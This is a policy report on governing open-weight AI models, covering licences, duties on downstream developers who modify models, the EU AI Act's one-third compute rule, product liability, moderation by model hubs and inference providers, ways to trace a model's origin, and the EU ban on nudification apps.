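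The newsletter Interconnected reports that US companies have been signing the agreements required by Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, and that nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds the licence's $20 million threshold. A signed agreement solves much of the enforcement problem because Moonshot knows who the other party is and can prove that it accepted the terms. Moonshot could use these agreements to restrict harmful uses as well as to collect money. The US government could also regulate the commercial relationships they create.

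A licence does little to stop people who intend serious harm. Someone planning a terrorist attack already risks prison, so the threat of a lawsuit from a developer such as Meta adds little deterrence. Use restrictions matter more when the law allows something the developer considers dangerous, such as certain kinds of surveillance or automated medical decisions. Well-meaning users can also learn from them what to avoid, and a model hub can cite them as grounds for removing a modified version. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) similarly concludes that responsible AI licences can express expectations but can't govern downstream harm on their own.

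Stronger enforcement would also have drawbacks. Developers use the same kind of terms to restrict competition. Meta, for example, forbade people to use Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models, a ban it lifted with Llama 3.1. Henderson and Lemley also worry that restrictive terms discourage good-faith research. They would prefer lawmakers to forbid harmful uses directly, which would also apply to people who had never seen a licence.

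California's AI Transparency Act combines licensing with legislation. It requires developers' licences to make other companies preserve hidden labels in AI-generated content. If a developer learns that a company has disabled the labels, it must revoke that company's licence within 96 hours, and the company must then stop using the system. The statute itself imposes the duty to stop, so that duty shouldn't depend on whether copyright protects the weights.

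### Would better documents help?

Chae and colleagues propose replacing the present mixture with a safety card, a standard usage policy and a licence designed for open-weight models. The safety card would list the models that the new model was built from or learned from, explain how its developer trained it to behave safely, and report how it responded to different kinds of harmful request. They adopt Meta's Llama 4 policy as the standard usage policy. Their licence is a revised Apache 2.0 that includes this policy and lets the developer withdraw permission from anyone who seriously breaks it.

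The safety card looks like the most useful of these because it can help without court enforcement. For example, it would warn a hospital to retest a model after fine-tuning it. But developers would fill in their own cards, and a company that renames a model to hide its origin has no reason to be honest about what the model was built from. The card is also meant for models on hubs, so Cursor's customers wouldn't necessarily have learned about Kimi from it.

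The revised licence would resolve the conflict between Apache 2.0 and a usage policy, but it can't give a developer copyright that the law doesn't recognise. Chae and colleagues also suggest making people acknowledge safety information and accept terms when they download a model. This would strengthen the developer's contract with those people, but not with anyone who gets a copy elsewhere. They accept that lawsuits will often be impractical and would also rely on user reports, reputation and action by hubs. They acknowledge that it is still unclear whether these measures would reduce misuse.

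One proposed clause would improve transparency but could be awkward to follow. Anyone who used a model or its outputs to train another model, and then made that model available, would have to start the new model's name with the original's. Under such a licence, Cursor might have had to call its model "Kimi Composer 2". A model merged from five others could need to include all five names.

The proposal could also discourage the developers it is meant to help, because they could lose the EU's exemption from some documentation duties if they adopted the new licence. They could keep the exemption by publishing the same model under the MIT licence with no usage policy.

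## Who answers for a model that someone else has modified?

Most rules for upstream developers are written as if a model will keep behaving much as it did when its developer tested it. But a downstream developer can remove the model's safeguards or make it more capable. A model that met every legal requirement at release can therefore be dangerous a month later in someone else's version. Lawmakers could put duties on whoever modifies a model, but those duties would fall on downstream developers as varied as students, start-ups, hospitals and multinationals, and few of them do anything dangerous.

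Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, examine what governments could do about downstream developers. They define these as anyone who changes another organisation's model, including someone who connects it to new tools without changing its weights. The group is growing quickly. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers adapt OpenAI's models, went from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

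A downstream developer may not know enough about the original training to notice that a change has weakened a safeguard, and an upstream developer can't foresee every change others will make.

### Guidance, upstream duties or direct duties

The lightest option is voluntary guidance, which might advise downstream developers to build only on well-documented models, report accidents to the upstream developer, and reassess the model after a risky change. Governments can issue guidance without passing a law, but anyone who wants to remove safeguards can ignore it. Courts may later use the guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

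Governments could instead make upstream developers guard against later misuse. They could require a developer to test what others might do to its model, vet the customers who want to fine-tune it, or block fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the original training compute. This would limit regulation to a few companies with money and expertise, many of which already take some of these steps. But a company might set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent isn't allowed to do or, to protect itself, forbid useful modifications. Williams and colleagues also concede that many of these duties would be impractical for open models, whose developers can't vet the people who download them.

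Direct duties on downstream developers would let a regulator act against the person who made the dangerous change. They would also cost small companies the most and give the regulator far more people to supervise, so Williams and colleagues would apply them only to a small subset of these developers.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, covering later modifications in any rules for upstream developers, and adding direct duties if modified models still cause enough harm. The order is sensible, but the last step depends on evidence that is hard to collect. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, possibly because it is difficult to trace a harm to a modification. Outside a few areas, such as sexual images of children, a government could wait a long time for clear evidence.

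### Medicines, aircraft and chemicals

Regulators in other industries already have rules for people who change someone else's product. A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a medicine must show regulators that the copy is equivalent to the original. In the EU and UK, the maker of an approved medicine only has to notify the regulator of minor changes, but needs approval for a change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness.

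In aviation, a company that wants to fit new wingtips to an approved aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, and to get one it must test how the wingtips affect the whole aircraft. If the change is very extensive, regulators may treat the result as a new design. The AI equivalent would be to test the whole modified model, since fine-tuning on one subject can weaken refusals on another.

The systems for regulating modified aircraft and medicines depend on a regulator having approved the original, so that it can compare the modified version with it. Outside China, most foundation models have no such approval. Aircraft and medicines also take factories to make, and airlines and pharmacies can refuse uncertified products, whereas anyone can copy a modified model.

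EU rules on certain chemicals that can be used to make bombs offer a parallel for duties on the original developer. Sellers must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. The provider of a hosted model could do the same with customers who want to fine-tune it, but a developer that has published its weights has no later transaction in which to check the people who modify them.

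### The EU's one-third rule

The EU has imposed direct duties, but on very few downstream developers. The AI Act recognises that someone can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, without specifying when that person takes on a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is training compute:

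compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

The Commission first proposed a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. It switched to a threshold relative to the original model's training compute because fine-tuning on a given amount of data takes more computation in a larger model. If the downstream developer can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

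A company whose changes pass the threshold has to document only those changes, and its copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company takes on all the duties of the Act's upper tier. The Commission's reason is that the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk.

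A company can also become the provider of a model it hasn't changed. This happens if the upstream developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company brings the model there inside its own product.

The one-third rule was still in place in December 2026. None of the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act described in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* affects it. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

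### What the rule catches and misses

Take a model with 70 billion parameters that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The line is:

⅓ × (3 × 10²⁴) = 10²⁴ FLOP

Fine-tuning this model on 100 million tokens takes:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10⁸) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about 24,000 times less than the line. At the speed and price used earlier for an H100 chip ($5 an hour), the fine-tuning costs about $150. To reach the line, a company would have to train on 2.4 trillion tokens and spend about $3.5 million.

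Removing a model's refusals can take as few as 64 examples, so the rule doesn't cover it. Nor does it cover many changes that make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most methods of improving a finished model raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and connecting a model to new tools may involve no training.

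The rule does cover large retraining, such as Cursor's training of Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, which by the company's account took about three times as much computation as the base model. Composer 2 may have crossed the threshold for systemic risk, because the Commission tells developers to include the computation behind any weights they start from. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the basis of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that was a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cursor could argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose, because the guidelines exempt models that are good at only a narrow set of tasks.

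The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the criterion today and expects more to meet it as downstream developers use more computation. A high threshold is reasonable for the documentation duties, since a summary of training data wouldn't stop someone from removing a model's refusals so that criminals can use it. The threshold is harder to defend when a company knowingly sells a version of a powerful model without its safeguards. That company has increased the risk and is easy to find, yet it has none of a provider's duties.

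The guidelines' wording leaves the European Commission some room to act. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, treats significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. Removing safeguards from a model with systemic risk could count as a significant change in that risk, however little compute it took. But the Commission's *General FAQ* gives a narrower reading, in which downstream developers become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on that answer would have good reason to object if the Commission later took the broader view.

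### California's count

California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold, which works well when one company does all the training. Suppose instead that one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10²⁵:

9 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The finished model is above the state's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computation to train the model, and neither company has. On the most natural reading, nobody has a frontier developer's duties for this model. Someone who uses little computation to fine-tune a model that was already above the threshold doesn't have those duties either.

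### Judging the change by its effect or purpose

Williams and colleagues propose a test that depends less on computation and would apply only if the original model was already regulated. A downstream developer would have duties if it had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that the modified model could pose an unacceptable risk. These reasons might include a warning from the upstream developer, a large improvement at dangerous tasks, or heavy use of computation. The duties would be to register with the authorities and to show either that the changes didn't raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that the downstream developer had dealt with the added risk.

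This test would cover the $150 fine-tuning run if its purpose was to remove refusals. It wouldn't cover a hospital that weakened refusals by accident and had no reason to suspect it, which is fair to the hospital but leaves the weakened model in use. The first condition also leaves a gap, because a downstream developer can greatly improve a model that was too small to be regulated. And because the modified model's abilities can only be tested after the modification, a developer can't always know beforehand whether the rules will apply.

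Article 25 of the AI Act sets a separate test based on purpose. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it changes a system's intended purpose to one the Act treats as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general chat system to build a recruiting tool. The tool sends CVs to the system with a fixed set of instructions and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company takes on the provider's duties because of what the tool is for, even though the company hasn't trained anything.

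The test is harder to apply when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and some people in human resources use it to compare candidates. If that counts as a new purpose, a great many ordinary employers become providers. Schnurr also doubts that the test suits an agent that takes up a high-risk task on its own, since nobody chose that purpose. The duties for recruiting tools and similar systems don't apply until 2 December 2027.

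| Test | Does it cover large retraining? | Does it cover cheap removal of safeguards? | Does it cover a high-risk use without retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third rule | Yes | No, on the Commission's narrower reading | No |
| Williams and colleagues' proposal | Often, if the original model was regulated | Yes, if the developer did it knowingly and the original model was regulated | Only if there is reason to expect unacceptable risk |
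| Purpose test in Article 25 | Only if the purpose becomes high-risk | Only if the purpose becomes high-risk | Yes |

The tests address different harms, so a government could use more than one. A purpose test protects job applicants and patients from careless companies. It does little to prevent the misuse of models for malware or weapons, because criminals don't declare their purpose.

### Who pays for the harm in Europe?

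Someone harmed by a modified model may want compensation, whatever duties the developers had beforehand. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

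The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear any losses their AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand would be liable under the directive if the agent injured someone, but not if it only lost them money.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it creates or increases a hazard and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. The one-third rule doesn't apply because the Commission's guidelines don't cover liability law. A company could therefore spend $150 on fine-tuning and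 become liable as a manufacturer while remaining far below the AI Act threshold.

Courts may find this definition awkward for foundation models. A careful upstream developer tests what happens when people remove its model's refusals, so a downstream developer might argue that the upstream developer foresaw the change in its original risk assessment. The directive also excuses a modifier if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. That makes more sense for a car with new brakes than for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects that weren't in the new training data.

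The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a model without safeguards and earns nothing from it is therefore exempt, but a company that builds that model into a product it sells can be liable for the whole product. It is less clear whether the exemption covers upstream developers such as Moonshot, which give away weights partly to attract paying customers. Courts will have to decide whether that makes the free download commercial, and whether a licence with restrictions counts as open source.

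The directive thus protects a patient injured by a defective medical tool much better than the victim of a criminal who used a freely downloaded model. Claims outside the directive depend on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about reviving the rules.

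### American lawsuits

In the United States, such claims mostly depend on state law, and courts have only begun to consider how responsibility passes along the supply chain. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to a final ruling on this. A mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, alleging that it had helped create the model behind the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed, including the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a final ruling on that claim.

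Under a common American rule, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. A developer that only publishes weights takes no part in building other people's products, so an injured person would probably have to show that the model was already defective when the downstream developer downloaded it. One could argue that safeguards anyone can remove are a defect, but the upstream developer would answer that the person who removed them caused the harm.

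Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Each of them can still argue that the others were at fault.

### Proving whose change caused the harm

Suppose that a clinic's software recommends a dangerous dose. One company trained the model, a second fine-tuned it on medical records, and a third wrote the instructions it follows in the clinic. An expert could put the same question to the original and the fine-tuned model 100 times each, with the same instructions. If the original recommends the dangerous dose twice and the fine-tuned model 30 times, the share of the risk that fine-tuning added is:

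(30 − 2) ÷ 30 ≈ 93%

This comparison is easier with open weights because the original model remains available, whereas the provider of a hosted model may have retired the relevant version. The expert still needs the exact modified model, the instructions and a record of the request, none of which an injured patient is likely to have.

Under the EU directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. When several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

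Some failures have no obvious culprit. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient. The maker of the first system releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate. The maker of the second system had tested it with the old estimates, so its alarms become less reliable even though nobody has changed it.

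### What developers must tell one another

The maker of the second system could have retested it if warned about the update. The AI Act requires some information sharing of this kind. Providers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that plan to build the model into their own systems, and must keep the documentation up to date. It covers the model's intended tasks, usage policy, architecture, size and accepted inputs, the tools needed to run it, and the sources of its training data.

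Open-source providers whose models fall below the systemic-risk tier are exempt from revealing how much computation they used. This can penalise the downstream developer. If the company fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model can't find or estimate the model's training compute, the company's threshold drops from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²², a thirtieth of the original.

Williams and colleagues recommend that upstream developers also explain which modifications are likely to increase risk, suggest tests for modified models and label each version clearly. A hospital would find this guidance more useful than a description of the model's architecture. They also point to EU food law, which requires every business to know who supplied a product and who bought it. Under a similar rule for AI, each downstream developer would record which model it started from and what it changed, so that investigators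 could trace the model's history after an accident.

For high-risk systems, Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical help the suppliers will give. The Act exempts suppliers of most open-source components from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A provider can easily arrange such an agreement with a company that sells access to a model, but this is much harder when the provider has downloaded the weights from a hub and the upstream developer doesn't know the provider exists.

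## Which companies can still act on a model whose weights are public?

An upstream developer gives up most of its control when it publishes a model's weights, but most people still depend on other companies for finding the model, running it or selling what they make with it. Any of those companies can refuse to provide its service. A refusal matters less when someone can easily manage without the company, which depends largely on the model's size.

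### How much memory a model needs

A computer can run a model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in the memory of its graphics card or AI chips. The weights need:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Each weight commonly takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes. People often compress weights to 4 bits, or half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality. The best graphics cards for home computers have about 32 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB.

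| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | H100 chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Stable Diffusion (images) | About 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | Part of one |
| Small language model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Part of one |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 2,080 GB | 520 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These figures leave out the memory that conversations take up, so in practice Kimi K2.5 needs a server with eight chips. Its mixture-of-experts design saves computation but not memory, because each token may need different parameters. A user who accepts slower answers can keep most of the weights in a computer's ordinary memory.

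Renting eight H100s at $5 per chip-hour costs $40 an hour, which won't deter a criminal group, but the company that rents them out can close the group's account. Small image models can run without rented hardware, so companies other than the developer have the least control over them, even though the clearest evidence of harm from open weights concerns image models.

| Company | What it can usually see | What it can do | Who is out of reach |
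|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Files, descriptions, uploaders' accounts | Remove, label or gate a model; close accounts | People who have the files or find them elsewhere |
| Inference provider | Requests, answers, customers' accounts | Filter requests; refuse to offer a model; suspend customers | People who run the model themselves |
| Cloud company | Customers' identities, payments and use of chips | Close accounts | People with their own hardware |
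| App store | The app and its developer | Reject or remove the app | People who use a website instead |
| Payment company | The seller and the payments | Stop processing payments | Free services |
| Business customer | What its supplier discloses | Set conditions in a contract; buy elsewhere | Everyone except its suppliers |

### What happened when Civitai changed its rules

Civitai is a hub for image models that also lets visitors generate images on its website. Most uploads are LoRA files, small add-ons that adapt a model to a particular style, character or person. Its rules were looser than Hugging Face's in early 2025, when only Hugging Face explicitly prohibited models of identifiable people made without their consent (*Deepfakes on Demand*, 2025).

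Payment companies pushed Civitai to tighten its content rules. In April 2025 it banned content depicting incest, self-harm and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, and stopped people from earning money from content that imitated real people. It lost its card processor anyway and paused card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company blamed payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe.

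Many of the models soon reappeared. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed their files. Advance notice is fair to people who have done nothing wrong, but it also gave users on the chat service Discord time to organise an effort to copy the files. By July, Hugging Face held more than 5,000 of the banned models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

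*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) tracked models with public weights across eight hubs. The day after Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, a large number of its models appeared on CivArchive, a website that catalogues models from other hubs and publishes no content rules. By May 2026, CivArchive listed 8,318 models with harmful purposes, including 997 (12%) that Civitai had already removed. The share of Civitai's removed models that are still available is unknown, because the study didn't count the ones that disappeared completely.

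The new rules also had little immediate effect on what people uploaded to Civitai. Wang and colleagues found 451 new models with harmful purposes there in April and 446 in May. Most of these models concerned sexual content in general, though, so the number of new models of real people could have fallen more than the total did.

### How consistently do hubs moderate?

Across the eight hubs, Wang and colleagues found 23,947 image models that openly advertised a harmful purpose. They counted a purpose as harmful if the published rules of any of seven hubs restricted it, so a model could count even if its own hub allowed it. Only three of the seven hubs restricted the largest category, sexualised poses and similar content. They also counted copies and versions separately. Two narrower figures are more useful for judging enforcement: 935 models imitated real people, which all seven hubs restricted,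 and 1,105 depicted minors in sexual contexts.

Hugging Face has often acted only after someone complained. In July 2025, journalists at Transformer sent it links to models that broke its rules, and it removed some of them (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). Transformer's later report, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found that most of the uploaders still seemed to have accounts, although some or all of their content was gone. Hugging Face was also inconsistent in 2023, when it removed models that imitated China's leader Xi Jinping singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*.

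Hugging Face has more control over its Spaces, which are demonstrations that run on the hub itself. Partnership on AI notes that a hub which runs models for visitors can monitor how the models are used, much as an application maker can. AI Forensics, a European research group, audited Spaces for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) and found that only 3% showed any sign of checking their output. The group also tested nine leading image-editing models on an AI-generated picture of a person, and seven undressed the person on request.

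To learn what people ask for, AI Forensics set up Spaces of its own. It found that 73% of requests were sexual, and that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone:

0.73 × 0.83 ≈ 61% of all requests

The proportion may differ on other Spaces, but the result shows that many people use a public service for this even though they could run a small image model at home. A hub that moderated its Spaces could stop people who want an easy tool, but not people willing to install one themselves.

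Hugging Face also has practical ways to improve. A week after the audit, AI Forensics announced a program that finds these Spaces automatically. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) explain in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that it submits a picture, then checks whether the result is sexual and still shows the same face. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% use software that usually lets a program query them this way. The method misses images of celebrities generated from a written description alone, but 96% of the abusive requests in their experiment concerned people who were not public figures.

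CivArchive also depends on Hugging Face, which stores many of the files it links to. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to 424 Hugging Face accounts, few enough to review. They also want hubs to share hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, so that one hub can recognise a file another has banned. People usually archive models as exact copies, which this would catch, but even a slight change to a file gives it a new hash.

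### Payment companies, app stores and business customers

Payment companies can force a change that public criticism hasn't achieved, because a hub that charges for its services can't easily operate without them. Tensor.Art, where many Civitai users had gone, restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025 under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies could also act against people who make harmful models to order. Wang and colleagues found 668 linked models whose makers advertised a price list and 914 completed commissions.

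But payment companies are poor judges of what should be available. They see transactions rather than models and lose almost no money by dropping one small website, so they have little reason to separate lawful work from abuse. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes how similar pressure on Itch.io, a shop for independent games, threatened legitimate art. A payment company can also cut off a business without the evidence or hearing that a court would require.

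App stores can check what an app does before they list it, and can remove it later. Alexandersson (2026) reports in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that the European Commission has asked Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop the spread of apps that undress people in photographs. Removing such an app makes it harder to find, but its developer can offer the same service on a website.

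Business customers can control the models their suppliers use. A hospital could require a software company to name the base model, test it again after fine-tuning and run a separate filter. A signed contract is easier to enforce than a licence attached to a download. But buyers have to know to ask, because a supplier may not volunteer the name of its base model, as happened with Cursor's use of Kimi.

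### Should inference providers have safety duties?

An inference provider usually receives the text of every request, so it can apply many of the controls that a developer loses when it publishes the weights. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that companies providing access to models may be able to prevent misuse at the lowest cost.

A company that can see misuse may not stop it. In 2023, OctoML generated images for Civitai's users on servers rented from Amazon. OctoML's executives had said that some of these images "could be categorized as child pornography". Civitai and OctoML announced new measures after journalists investigated, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. More recently, Wang and colleagues found that one inference provider, Runware, offered 3,928 of the image models in their study, but they couldn't measure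 how often customers used them.

The counter-terrorism organisation that tested 27 models in July 2026 wants safety duties to extend along a model's supply chain to cloud companies, hubs and inference providers. Inference providers would carry out proportionate checks on customers who run models at scale without safeguards. The organisation worries that someone could remove the refusals from a very large model and sell access to it from a country with weak rules. Buyers could then use a highly capable model that never refuses, without needing their own hardware.

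Cost is one objection, since inference providers often sell access to the same open models and compete on price. The computing cost needn't be high. A filter with 1 billion parameters that reads everything going into and out of Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, would add about:

1 billion ÷ 32 billion ≈ 3%

Staff to review alerts and deal with wrongly blocked customers would probably cost more, which favours large providers over small ones.

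Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. Some companies choose open models because they don't want anyone to store their requests, and a provider that keeps no records can't notice a suspicious pattern that develops over several weeks. The conflict is worse for a cloud company that rents out whole machines, because it would have to inspect its customers' private data to find out what they were running. It would be more reasonable to ask cloud companies only to verify who rents large numbers of chips, and to ask companies that already process requests to monitor them.

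The most serious objection to a duty on inference providers is that strict rules in one country may send customers to another, just as Civitai's rules sent models to other hubs. But moving a file is much easier than finding a company with enough chips to run a trillion-parameter model. The duty would therefore work best for the largest models, particularly if the main countries with data centres adopted similar rules. It would do little about image models that people run at home.

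Providers could also avoid much of the cost and intrusion by checking models instead of people. A provider that offers a fixed list of models can test each one before adding it. If a customer uploads a model, the provider can test whether it refuses harmful requests. If it doesn't, the provider can ask the customer how they plan to use it. The customer may not have bad intent, because security teams and researchers have good reasons to use such models.

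### Can anyone tell where a model came from?

To enforce rules on a particular model, a company has to recognise it even after someone has renamed or changed it. Casper and colleagues review three methods for tracing a model's origin or training.

A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a model. The developer can train the model to respond in an unusual way to a secret prompt, or change the weights slightly to form a recognisable pattern. Other watermarks exist only in the program that generates the text, and users of an open-weight model can switch those off.

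Ancestry inference needs no preparation by the developer. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but they usually stay much closer to the original's than to an unrelated model's. A statistical test of this similarity can indicate whether two models were trained independently. Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping a hub as large as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. An inference provider could compare each uploaded model with only a few hundred well-known ones.

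Proof of training uses cryptography to show that a developer trained a model in a certain way, for example without a particular dataset. It can do this without revealing the data the developer did use. Producing the proof currently takes far too much computation for a model with billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens.

| Method | Does it survive modification? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
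| Watermark in the weights | Sometimes. Compression, fine-tuning, merging or removing some of the weights can erase many current marks. | Even the stronger marks are vulnerable to distillation and combined attacks. |
| Ancestry inference | Often, after ordinary fine-tuning | It struggles with merged or distilled models and with people who deliberately hide a model's origin. |
| Proof of training | No. The proof covers one set of weights, so a modified model needs a new one. | It costs too much for large models and can't easily cover complex safety training. |

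Ancestry inference looks the most useful today. Removing a model's refusals can take very little training, so the modified weights should still closely resemble the originals. But the test can only identify which model someone started from, and a hospital's careful adaptation could look just as similar, so a company would still have to test how the model behaves. It would also need to allow for errors before acting against a customer, because two models can look related by chance.

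Developers have done little to make tracing easier. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025 and found no mention of any of these methods.

### The EU's ban on nudification

A government can instead regulate what a product does, whichever model it uses. The EU's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to undress people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people who haven't explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material.

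The ban applies mainly to providers, the companies that put an AI system on the EU market. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out the legal text. A provider breaks the rules if its system either is meant to produce the banned material or lacks adequate safeguards and lets people foreseeably and repeatedly get that material without significant technical changes. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A general image generator can therefore be illegal even if its maker never intended it to be misused.

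The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. An app with a turnover of €1 million a year would face at most:

0.07 × €1,000,000 = €70,000

The fine may only modestly deter a small company whose whole business is making fake nude images of people, so the power to take its app off the market could matter more.

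How the ban applies to open weights is less clear, because it covers AI systems and a file of weights is only one component of a system. Alexandersson thinks someone who adapts a model and offers a finished tool for undressing people can fall under the ban, but distributing the weights alone may not. The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to banned systems. It is also unclear whether adding a LoRA file counts as a significant technical change. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

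The ban also covers deployers who use a system to make this material. Alexandersson takes this to include private individuals, which is doubtful because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. National criminal law may still apply to them, especially if they share the images or the images show children.

Someone who already has an image model and a suitable LoRA file can keep using both at home. The police may find the resulting images on a seized computer or after the person shares them. Until then, no hub, inference provider or app store can see what the person is doing, and none can switch the model off.

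## Can governments restrict weights that are already public?

A government can't recall weights that people all over the world have copied, but it can regulate who publishes new ones and what companies and public bodies do with existing copies. People who argue about "banning open models" often mean different policies. A government can forbid domestic developers to publish weights, ban the use of foreign models, make companies that host models liable for harm, or stop buying the models.

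| Measure | Law that might allow it | Who would enforce it | What existing copies make impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidding a country's own developers to publish | In the US, a new statute or a change to export rules, within constitutional limits. In China, the catalogue of restricted technology exports. | The US Commerce Department; China's commerce ministry | Withdrawing anything published before the rule |
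| Banning the use of foreign models | In the US, emergency economic powers and supply-chain rules | The Commerce and Treasury departments | Finding private use on computers that nobody inspects |
| Making hosts liable | Most securely, a new statute | Courts or a regulator | Reaching people who run their own copies |
| Limiting government purchases | Procurement law | The agencies that buy software | Nothing on the government's own machines, but other copies are unaffected |

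Purchasing limits are legally the simplest because a government can choose its suppliers. Sharma notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works this way. The annual defence bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Everyone else can still use the models, although a contractor may find it easier to drop one altogether than to keep it out of government work.

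### What would a ban on foreign models require?

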